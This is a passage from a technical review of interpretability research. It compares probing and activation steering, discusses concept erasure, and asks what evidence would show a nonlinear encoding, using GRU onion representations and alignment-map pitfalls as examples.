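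*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses the same range of steering strengths α for single layers, groups of layers and all layers. At any given α, steering more layers therefore makes the total intervention larger. This is still true when α is set as a fraction of each activation's length, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), because adding 10% at every layer is a larger intervention than adding 10% at one.

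The number of steered token positions isn't a reliable measure of dose either. Gao and colleagues, in their work on the cylindrical hypothesis, recorded the strength at which most of Gemma's outputs became incoherent. It was 50 when they steered only the last prompt token, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 3 for all prompt and output tokens. But it was also 50 for all output tokens, although that meant steering up to 32 positions instead of one. For Llama, the corresponding strengths were 80, 5, 3 and 80. Using the same strength for all four arrangements would barely affect the model in some and make its output incoherent in others.

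A fairer comparison varies the strength separately for each arrangement, up to the point where the text breaks down, and compares the best results at equal fluency. The experimenter should also try applying the total strength at one site. If steering four layers at α = 1 works no better than steering one of them at α = 4, the experimenter need not suppose that the concept is distributed. The random-vector control should use vectors of the same lengths at the same sites.

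The strongest evidence for a distributed encoding would be a behaviour that steering at a single site cannot produce at any strength, but that moderate steering at several sites together can. The experimenter could then leave out one site at a time. If any three of four sites are enough but no two are, the model behaves like the four-copy example with k = 3. If one particular site must always be included, steering at the other sites may only be strengthening an effect that was too weak at that site.

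## What does it show when a concept can be read but not steered?

A linear probe that reads a concept accurately shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. If adding a vector for the concept then changes nothing, the model may be ignoring the information, or the experimenter may have chosen a direction that works for reading but not for steering. In a study of medical questions, 29 ways of steering failed to correct a type of error that a probe could detect. But deleting the direction made the answers worse, so the model did depend on something along it.

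### Why a good probe can be a bad steering vector

A probe can use anything that accompanies the concept in its training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can even score well by memorising individual words. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they give the words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too.

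The best direction for reading a concept can also differ from the best one for changing it, as in Park and colleagues' analysis of the final layer. Suppose that c is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and that the activation has two coordinates,

h = (c + n, n),

where n is an unrelated quantity that averages zero. The second coordinate alone carries no information about c, but subtracting it from the first gives c exactly, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0). Half the squared length of a push along the probe direction goes into lowering the second coordinate, which doesn't change the concept and may disrupt whatever the model uses n for.

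Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters with a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. A small λ corrects for other variation, as (1, −1) does in the example, and a very large λ gives Δμ itself. To compare directions fairly, they chose strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to Δμ than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Δμ wasn't always the best choice. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

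The angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it depends on the concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an angle near 0° for output format and about 83° for hallucination. At 83°, a push along the detection direction moves the activation only 12% as far along the control direction as an equal push along the control direction itself. Rotating the steering direction partly fixed the steering failure.

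Steering may not be able to change every property that a probe can read. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that could read, before the model answered, whether the answer would be correct. Seven ways of choosing a steering direction produced no consistent improvement on new questions, although the tests were small. If a model lacks a fact it needs, its activations may reveal that it will answer incorrectly, but steering them towards "correct" doesn't supply the fact.

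### Sorting failures into three regimes

Jayadev Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* makes the most explicit proposal for telling failures apart. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. If U stands for those final steps, Billa compares two readings of the activation h:

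logit lens: U(h)
MLP probe: U(h + f(h)),

where f is a small neural network trained to correct the activation. Each reading gets a score for how often the right next token comes out on top. The two scores define three regimes.

- Both scores are low. The concept is absent at that layer, and no steering method can work.
- The logit lens scores low and the MLP probe scores high. Billa calls the concept "nonlinearly encoded" and expects a difference of means to fail.
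- The logit lens scores high. The concept is aligned with the output, and a difference of means should work.

To test the scheme, Billa wrote 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each family, Billa compared the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer with the largest rise in the target answer's probability from steering. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

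Some of this correlation comes from families in which both numbers were close to zero. Among families with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. The method also helped in choosing a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector for "Paris" at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", while adding it at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect.

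The family for even and odd numbers (parity) fits badly. The paper's introduction gives parity a peak logit-lens accuracy of 0.02, and a later passage puts parity-related concepts below 0.05. If those figures are right, the method correctly rejects parity. But the detailed results for Gemma-2-2B list 0.265, the sixth highest of any family, and steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. If the detailed figure is right, parity is an exception. The likely reason is a poor steering vector, since more than 13,000 tokens ranked above the target when Billa passed the vector through the unembedding.

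The measurements don't justify the label "nonlinearly encoded". The logit lens is linear apart from the rescaling, but it is only one of many possible linear readouts, and it wasn't trained to find the concept. The MLP probe was, in addition to being nonlinear. A gap between their results could therefore mean that the concept has an ordinary linear direction that the unembedding doesn't pick up.

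Billa's own results point this way. Logistic probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer for all five of the study's broader tasks, including early layers where steering did nothing. But if the probes separated the same groups of prompts that Billa used to build the steering vectors, this accuracy would be weak evidence, because always guessing "not the target" would be right on 90% of the geography prompts and 98% of the sequence prompts. The tuned lens, which adds a trained linear correction before the unembedding, provides better evidence. It raised accuracy on geography at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B from 0.26 to 0.70 without any nonlinearity.

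Billa argues that the gap remaining after this correction is nonlinear, but the tuned lens was trained on general web text and the MLP probe on prompts about the concept itself. A fair comparison would use a linear correction trained on those same prompts. Until someone makes that comparison, the middle regime shows only that a concept is misaligned with the output at that layer, which is still a good reason to expect steering towards a particular answer there to fail.

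### Errors that a probe detects and steering doesn't correct

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. Liu labelled a long wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A linear probe distinguished these answers from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy. It distinguished them from other kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

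None of the 29 ways of steering reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. These included differences of means, probe directions, combinations of several directions, and steering at up to five layers. A typical targeted vector changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering still changed 38–56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in full. Steering along a direction shared by all kinds of error cut accuracy by 12.1 points. Across questions, the probe's confidence was uncorrelated with the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

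Liu then deleted the overthinking direction at layer 16. This replaces h with h − (h·d)d, where d is the difference of means scaled to length 1. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, as 177 right answers became wrong and 131 wrong ones became right. Liu also tried deleting random directions ten times on 300 of the questions, which changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average and by −2.0 at worst. The model's answers therefore depend on something along the overthinking direction, so the failure of steering to correct them isn't evidence that the direction is irrelevant.

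It is less clear what they depend on, because this kind of deletion removes everything that varies along d. In the two-coordinate example, it turns (c + n, n) into (0, n) and so destroys a copy of n along with c. LEACE, a standard method for erasing concepts, is more careful. For a concept with numerical value z, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives it as

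r(h) = h − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ],

where μ and Σ are now the mean and covariance of all the activations and σ is their covariance with z. When z has two values, Σ⁻¹σ is the best probe direction and σ points along the difference of means. LEACE thus reads the concept along the probe direction and subtracts it along the difference of means. In the example it leaves (n, n), with c gone and n untouched.

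Liu calls the deletion LEACE in the abstract but explains in the paper that it is only a simpler relative. A variant that partly adjusts for other variation lowered the score by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant, so some of the original damage may have come from other information along d. Liu also found that 88% of the overthinking vector's squared length lay along the direction shared by all kinds of error. Liu's two possible explanations are that the direction overlaps with others that the model needs for medical reasoning, or that the model needs this direction itself.

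The signal may also appear too late to be useful. The 71.6% probe read the last token of a finished answer. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached only 54.4%, where chance is 50%. Much of what the later probe detects may therefore result from the reasoning going wrong rather than cause it.

A small neural network that adjusted each activation differently raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). The improvement may come from tailoring the adjustment to each input, which a linear map could also do. For example, moving every activation part of the way towards the average for correct answers shifts each one differently. Nonlinear probes also classified the errors no better than linear ones, so the improvement doesn't show that the model encodes overthinking nonlinearly.

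### Paper losses and settled losses

People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, than after a loss they have settled. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether language models show this effect and whether a model's internal representation of "settled" controls its choices.

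In the first experiment, 25 models read stories about gains and losses, then chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 francs and rated their risk preference from 1 to 5. The framing affected their answers, but not in the way it affects people's. For example, the models bet more after larger settled losses, whereas people bet less.

Walsh and Barkett then computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of stories that differed in whether the outcome was settled. In new pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction 75–93% of the time, depending on the set. But when the two stories in a pair lay further apart, the model's bets (r = 0.07) and risk preferences (r = 0.001) did not differ more between them.

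Steering had no clear effect either. At all five strengths, the median change was zero for both bets and risk preferences. The mean bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether Walsh and Barkett steered towards "settled" or towards "on paper". They argue that the push can't simply have been too weak, because the effect did not reverse with the direction. That doesn't follow, because a vector that is too weak has no detectable effect in either direction, and small random shifts can then go the same way in both cases.

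Walsh and Barkett's positive control leaves their result inconclusive. They asked the model to classify each story as settled or on paper, a judgement that the direction should affect if it affects anything. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. The model's classifications were only 52% accurate even without steering. Walsh and Barkett steered at one layer and only at the last token, so the direction could have an effect at a layer or token position they didn't test. Their results are consistent with the model representing the concept without using it when it bets, but they don't establish this.

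### Steering without a readable answer

Some vectors steer well even though the answer can't be read with the logit lens at any layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six models. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. A combination of task and model counted as readable if the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens on more than 10% of examples at some layer. Of the 72 combinations, ten were steerable but not readable, and only three were readable but not steerable.

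In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital up to 88% of the time, while the logit lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6%. Passing successful function vectors through the unembedding gave meaningless lists of tokens. Nadaf concludes that such a vector is more like an instruction to name the capital than a push towards "Paris", and that later layers compute the answer.

Evidence from function vectors suggests that steering doesn't require alignment with the output. These vectors often worked best in early layers (around the sixth of 32 for capitals), but the answer became readable only in late layers, if at all. Billa's vectors pushed towards one particular answer, so alignment with the output mattered more for them.

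The contrast between reading and steering is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The vector represents the task, but the logit lens was used to look for the answer, and a probe for the task might have succeeded easily. The scoring also differed. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere within a few tokens, while the logit lens was scored only on the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction. Yet even after steering, the right capital was among the top ten predictions at most 7.8% of the time, which suggests that many of the correct answers came at least one token later.

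Nadaf also trained MLP probes, with a control task for each. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten unreadable cases. For the colours of objects, they had the right answer in the top ten 82–88% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88–99%, because there are few common colours to guess from. Without the control, Nadaf would have concluded that the activations contained the answer in all six models.

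### Keeping probes to directions that affect the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a steering vector into three factors. They choose a set of tokens that express the concept and let r be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. If p contains the model's next-token probabilities and J the derivatives of the token scores with respect to the activation, then a small push v changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by about

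Cov(r, Jv) = sd(Jv) · sd(r) · corr(r, Jv),

with every token weighted by its probability in p.

- Capacity, sd(Jv), is how strongly the push changes the scores of likely tokens relative to one another.
- Responsiveness, sd(r), depends only on the context. If the concept's tokens have total probability q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% and 0.01 when q is 0.01%.
- Alignment, corr(r, Jv), is how far the tokens whose scores rise are the ones that express the concept.

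Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, as in the product example, where the right direction to push depended on a second variable. The best direction for a concept also changed with context. A direction that was ideal in one context kept at most 40% of the achievable alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers.

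Capacity was concentrated in a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream, and ordinary probes often missed them. Shafran and Geva trained "causal probes" to use these directions. For each concept and layer, they found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity and projected the probe onto their span after every training step. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Causal probes often steered about as well as a difference of means.

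Comparing an ordinary probe with a causal probe, which is confined to the directions that most affect the output, helps to tell whether steering failed because the direction was poor or because the model doesn't use the concept. If steering along the ordinary probe fails but the causal probe reads the concept almost as well and steers it, the original direction was the problem. If the causal probe can't read the concept at all, the information lies outside the directions that most affect the output, which suggests that the model doesn't use it there. If the causal probe reads the concept well but still doesn't steer it, the concept's words may be too unlikely in that context, or the right direction may vary between contexts. A probe confined to 128 random directions would be a useful control, since a concept may be readable from almost any subspace of that size.

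Successful steering with a causal probe shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model relies on the concept when it isn't being steered.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Azizi and colleagues, who improved steering by removing the directions to which later layers were most sensitive. The matrix that defines capacity is also the main part of their steering Hessian, so high-capacity directions and sharp directions are nearly the same. The results may differ because Azizi and colleagues removed only the 15 sharpest directions, while causal probes can use 128. The most useful directions may be sensitive ones just below those 15. The starting points also differed. A difference of means already has 26% more capacity than an ordinary probe, so it may have less to gain.

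### Evidence that a concept is unused

A weak steering effect alone is poor evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports that steering along linear directions at a site known to affect behaviour had an effect that grew steadily with steering strength but never became large enough.

Erasing a concept is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the method of removing a property from a model's activations and measuring how its predictions change, and found that the model did not always use the properties that probes read well. If erasing a concept changes nothing, that is evidence that the model doesn't use it, but only if the information is really gone. In the astronomy model, LEACE removed all linear information about a property of galaxies, but after one more attention step a linear probe could read the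 property almost as well as before. Researchers therefore need to run a new probe later in the model, and to erase the concept at several layers if it returns. Self-repair, in which another component takes over, can also hide the effect of erasure.

Linear erasure can also leave nonlinear information about the concept behind. In one comparison in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier identified the concept with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE, a linear erasure method, was applied and 84.5% afterward.

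The test must also be able to detect an effect. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) offers a good template for a positive control. It erased information about the spoken words from two speech models, and accuracy fell to 0.3% or less on every task. Random erasure of the same size lowered one model's accuracy by only 4.0 and 1.5 points on two tasks that depend on the words. Averaging can also obscure an effect. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), erasing negation at layer 6 of BERT cut accuracy on an inference task from 59% to 45.7%, but the average over deep layers showed a slight improvement.

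For some concepts, erasure has no clear meaning. *LIBERTy* (2026) points out that a symptom can be absent, but a person's occupation can only change from one to another. In such cases, replacing the value makes more sense than removing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) also found that replacing a value tended to be more complete and reliable than removing it.

Patching the whole activation does this however the concept is encoded. The two prompts should differ only in the concept, and the model should respond to them differently, or there is no effect to transfer. In Nadaf's patching experiments, tasks where steering worked poorly, such as spelling words backwards, showed no recovery at any layer in five of the six models. But both of the runs that Nadaf patched between relied on steering vectors, so where the vectors failed, there was little to recover.

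The best evidence that a concept is irrelevant at a site is that erasing it and patching the whole activation both leave the behaviour unchanged, while the same operations on a known concept at that site change it. Liu doesn't provide this evidence, because erasure had an effect, and neither do Walsh and Barkett, who tried neither test. Walsh and Barkett could find two stories that differ only in whether a loss is settled and on which Gemma bets differently. They could then patch the last token's activation at layer 18 from one story into the other. If this didn't change the bet, but patching between stories with different amounts of money did, they would have good evidence that the last token at that layer doesn't carry the settled status to the bet. Patching the other tokens would then show whether the information reaches the bet by another route.

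## What would prove that an encoding is nonlinear?

Small recurrent networks provide the clearest case of a nonlinear encoding. They store each token of a sequence at its own magnitude instead of in its own direction. In the smallest of these, interventions that assumed a linear subspace for each position never worked, while one based on magnitudes worked 83% of the time. The evidence from pretrained language models is much weaker, partly because a flexible enough nonlinear intervention can succeed even on a network with random weights.

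### A sequence stored in one vector

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks called gated recurrent units (GRUs) on a repeat task. The network reads up to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols, and then a marker, then has to repeat the tokens in order. Unlike a transformer, a GRU can't look back at earlier tokens. It keeps a single vector, the hidden state, so everything it needs for the answer must be in that vector when the marker arrives.

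After each token, the hidden state h changes to

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t,

where u_t is the new content and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate z_t holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry. A value near 1 overwrites the old content and a value near 0 keeps it.

In the largest networks, the gates for different groups of entries close sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own subspace. In the small networks, all the gates close gradually and together. Suppose they take the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08 for three tokens. The network writes the first token at a scale of 0.5, and the next two updates shrink it to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.37. The second token ends up at a scale of 0.18 and the third at 0.08, so each token's scale encodes its position.

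Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network gets the tokens back by peeling off one layer at a time. In a simplified version, each token has 0.4 times the scale of the one before:

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …,

where x_j is the vector for the token in position j. The scales after the first add up to at most 0.4/(1 − 0.4) = 0.67, so the first token dominates and the network outputs it. The network then receives that token as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves the second token as the largest. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network that works this way, and it repeated sequences perfectly in all five training runs.

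### Why no subspace isolates the second token

An example with two symbols and two positions is enough to show why this encoding is nonlinear. The table lists how much of each symbol's vector is in the hidden state.

| Sequence | Amount of a | Amount of b | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.4 | 0 | a |
| ab | 1 | 0.4 | b |
| ba | 0.4 | 1 | a |
| bb | 0 | 1.4 | b |

The two amounts always add up to 1.4, so the four states lie on a straight line in the order of the table. A linear probe can read the first token by cutting the line in the middle, but not the second, which alternates between a and b along the line. Both tokens vary along this line, so patching the position on it replaces both.

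Adding a vector can change a single token, but the right vector depends on the current state. Adding 0.4(b − a) turns aa into ab. Adding 2.5 times as much turns aa into ba, so increasing the steering strength changes the first token instead of changing the second one more. If the sequence is already ab, adding 0.4(b − a) gives 0.6 of a and 0.8 of b, which the network would read out as ba.

A plane can contain a circular feature and nothing else, but any subspace that contains one layer of an onion representation also contains the others. Feucht and colleagues group the two together because neither stores a value as a direction.

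### Three hypotheses about the same network

Csordás and colleagues didn't start with the onion. They tested three explanations in turn.

1. **Each position has its own linear subspace.** They used a variant of distributed alignment search that assigns each dimension of the rotated hidden state to at most one position. They then patched some positions from another sequence, and counted a success only if the network produced the whole expected sequence.
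2. **Each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own linear subspace.** A network could use such pairs by looking up the one that begins with the token it has just produced. To change one token, the researchers had to patch the pairs on either side of it.
3. **Each position has its own magnitude.** To replace the token in position j, they added a scaled difference between two learned vectors, one for each symbol:

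h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b.

Here g, γ, β and b are learned separately for each entry of the hidden state. The table shows how often each intervention succeeded.

| Entries in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
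| Magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The magnitude formula worked 94% of the time in the largest network, even though that network has a linear subspace for every position. A successful nonlinear intervention therefore doesn't prove that an encoding is nonlinear. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the formula's separate scale for each entry lets it imitate the large network's gates, which also close in order.

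The case for a nonlinear encoding in the small networks depends just as much on the failure of the linear methods. Csordás and colleagues also trained control networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. These networks can't peel off layers, so they have to store the sequence differently. With 64 entries, the linear method for pairs succeeded 95% of the time in the control networks and 1% in the ordinary ones, so it can find linear subspaces in a vector of that size when they exist. With 48 entries, it succeeded only 18% of the time in the control networks, but those networks were also poor at the task. The evidence is therefore stronger for 64 entries than for 48.

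By a rough count, the magnitude formula has 1,600 adjustable parameters in the smallest network, about as many as the linear method for single positions, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its success. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the learned decay, accuracy fell to 21%. They thought of the formula only after the linear hypotheses had failed and they had inspected the gates, but they then tested it with interventions, which are a separate source of evidence.

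The comparison isn't perfectly even. The magnitude intervention requires knowing which token is being replaced, while the linear ones take their values from another run. The single-position test was also harder because it changed about half the positions at once. But the pair test changed one token at a time, and the intervention still succeeded only 1% of the time.

Reading the sequence gave similar results. In the ordinary networks with 64 entries, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a probe with a hidden layer recovered 4%. A probe that identified and removed one token at a time recovered 97%. A general-purpose nonlinear probe can miss a nonlinear encoding almost completely, so its failure doesn't show that a concept is absent.

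A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could still choose a different variable, as in the earlier example of squared distance, and call the hidden state a linear encoding of how much of each symbol it contains. The token in each position is the more natural variable, because the task is to output those tokens and most combinations of amounts don't correspond to any sequence. However, the network only reads out whichever symbol is present in the largest amount.

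### Alignment maps

The onion formula came from a specific idea about how the network stores position. Without such an idea, a researcher can train an alignment map, an invertible function f that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates so that a concept can be changed separately from the rest. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, writes the general intervention as

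h′ = f⁻¹( f(h) + Σ αᵢeᵢ ),

where eᵢ is the i-th axis in the new coordinates and αᵢ is the size of the change along it. If f is a rotation, the formula reduces to h + Σ αᵢvᵢ, which is ordinary steering with fixed directions vᵢ. For patching, αᵢ is the difference between two runs in coordinate i.

If f is nonlinear, the same change in the new coordinates can move different activations in different directions. For example, f could convert a two-dimensional activation into its length and its angle. Adding 1 to the length would then move each activation away from the origin, in the direction given by its angle.

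*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this freedom makes success too easy. It proves, under five assumptions, that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is an invertible function f under which patching the network always gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts written in a finite vocabulary can.
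- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

In the proof, the map f itself performs the algorithm's computation. Every input has its own activation, so f can determine the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable and put the result in one coordinate. Patching that coordinate usually creates a combination of coordinate values that no input produces. The inverse f⁻¹ can then map this combination to any activation that makes the network give the required answer. Infinitely many activations do so for each answer, so f⁻¹ can map each combination to a different one.

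The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train one on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The prompts had the form "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the algorithm's variable was the order in which the names appeared. With a reversible neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the problem also occurs in models the theorem doesn't cover.

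Another of their experiments is more telling, because the right answer was known. They trained small networks to decide whether

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆).

A network could check the two brackets separately, or it could check x₃ = x₄ once and combine the result with "x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first method and others to use the second. From the second layer on, linear maps scored perfectly for the method a network actually used and about 65–75% for the other. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both.

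Linear maps had an advantage in this experiment because training had placed the variables in particular neurons. Researchers can't assume this about an unknown network. They need to allow some nonlinear maps to discover a nonlinear encoding, but if they allow every map, they can't rule anything out.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't guarantee a correct result either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes linear maps that join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. Patching along a line between them makes the first direction appear to control the output.

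Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and later layers don't use it. The model outputs "are" when the second coordinate is positive and "is" when it is negative. Both phrases are singular, so they sit at (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1) from "the woman" into "the man" gives (0, 0.5), so the model outputs "are". Gender has no effect on the verb in this network, but the experiment makes it look as if it does.

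Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps that did this in Pythia-1B. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone.

The researchers found a more plausible false feature in Llama-3.1-8B when they looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Removing the carry in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They had found no such variable using rotations, but they found one using the slightly more flexible map. When they deleted its two dimensions, accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left accuracy at about 99.1%. They acknowledge that backup components could have hidden some of the damage.

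Plotting the patched coordinates is a further check. For a real feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, singular prompts lay in the region where patching produced singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region where it produced plural verbs. For the false features, both groups lay in a neutral region, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction along which the output changed. This check needs no assumption about how flexible the map is, but it is easy to apply only when the map has one or two coordinates.

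### Testing a nonlinear map

The most promising reply to the theorem is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it, because a map that works as a lookup table has no entry for a new input. In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested on new sentences, but the names could be the same as in training. When they used entirely new names, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, but a linear map also did reasonably well there.

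Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make generalisation the main test of a good explanation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map gives an experimenter control over the output. But researchers usually want to predict what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. Geiger, Harding and Icard also write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks. That matches the result for one variable, for which accuracy stayed near 50%, but not the perfect scores on random language models.

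Generalisation can show that a trained network has the variable, but not that the encoding is nonlinear. In the names experiment, for example, the nonlinear map may have done better than the linear one only because it was easier to fit. A fair comparison has to give the linear map enough dimensions and training data, and test it on the same new inputs.

A second approach is to limit the map's complexity. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps followed the model's own accuracy most closely. Sutter and colleagues thought this suggested a linear encoding but could not formally justify the inference. Researchers had the same argument about probes. They proposed measuring accuracy against complexity, or penalizing a probe for the amount of information needed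 to describe it, but did not agree on how much complexity to allow.

Using a specific formula avoids some of this difficulty. The onion intervention cannot perform general computation, and its predicted decay with position could have been wrong. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) restricts interventions with a projection instead, which lets the experimenter compare the size of each edit with the changes that ordinary patching produces.

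The third check is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of anything the network learned. The two scores can't simply be subtracted, because in the 31- and 70-million-parameter Pythia models, the nonlinear maps worked better before training than after it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models' activations concentrate in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to recover.

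When a nonlinear method succeeds and a linear one fails, an experimenter needs two controls before treating the difference as evidence of a nonlinear encoding. The first is to run the nonlinear method on a random network. The second is to run the linear method on a network or concept known to be linear, as in the repeat task.

### Does a pretrained language model have one?

In one sense, every language model contains nonlinear encodings. If two values each have a direction, their product is already encoded nonlinearly, as in the earlier example of two signs. It matters whether later layers use such a value without first representing it along its own direction.

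In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that no pretrained large language model was known to use a nonlinear representation in this way. They kept the claim in a later version that cites research from 2026. They mention the Othello model, but also the linear directions that Nanda and colleagues later found in it.

Some lists of nonlinear encodings are longer because they use "nonlinear" more broadly. Sutter and colleagues include the circle of weekdays and the helix for numbers, both of which lie in linear subspaces. They also cite an experiment in which nonlinear probes read sentence structure better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. That result does not establish whether the model uses the information.

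Kim has since proposed refusal as a candidate, reporting that a nonlinear map changed it in two pretrained models while a linear map trained for the same purpose had little effect. The nonlinear map's success varied by layer, which is some evidence that it can't produce the change at every layer regardless of what the layer encodes. But the main experiments didn't include a model with random weights. Established linear methods also changed refusal, so it doesn't look like a concept that only a nonlinear intervention can change.

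Onions may be less likely in transformers than in GRUs because a GRU has to fit the whole sequence into one vector, while a transformer can look back at the original tokens. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a separate direction for every combination would require 270 directions, far more than the 64 entries in a small GRU's vector. An onion needs only 30 directions. Csordás and colleagues argue, without testing it, that large language models could face similar pressure because they represent a vast number of features in a comparatively small residual stream.

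Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP. This removes most of the information in a vector's overall length but preserves the relative sizes of its component vectors, so an onion representation could still work after rescaling. An experimenter looking for values stored as magnitudes should therefore compare the components within an activation as well as measure its total length.

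The carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B shows how hard it is to establish even a plausible case of nonlinear encoding. The model adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, yet the carry can't be found with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open that the model encodes it nonlinearly, but the model may not compute a carry at all. Feucht and colleagues found that it uses circles for small sums, including one with a period of 100, which can help to determine the tens digit without a separate variable for the carry.

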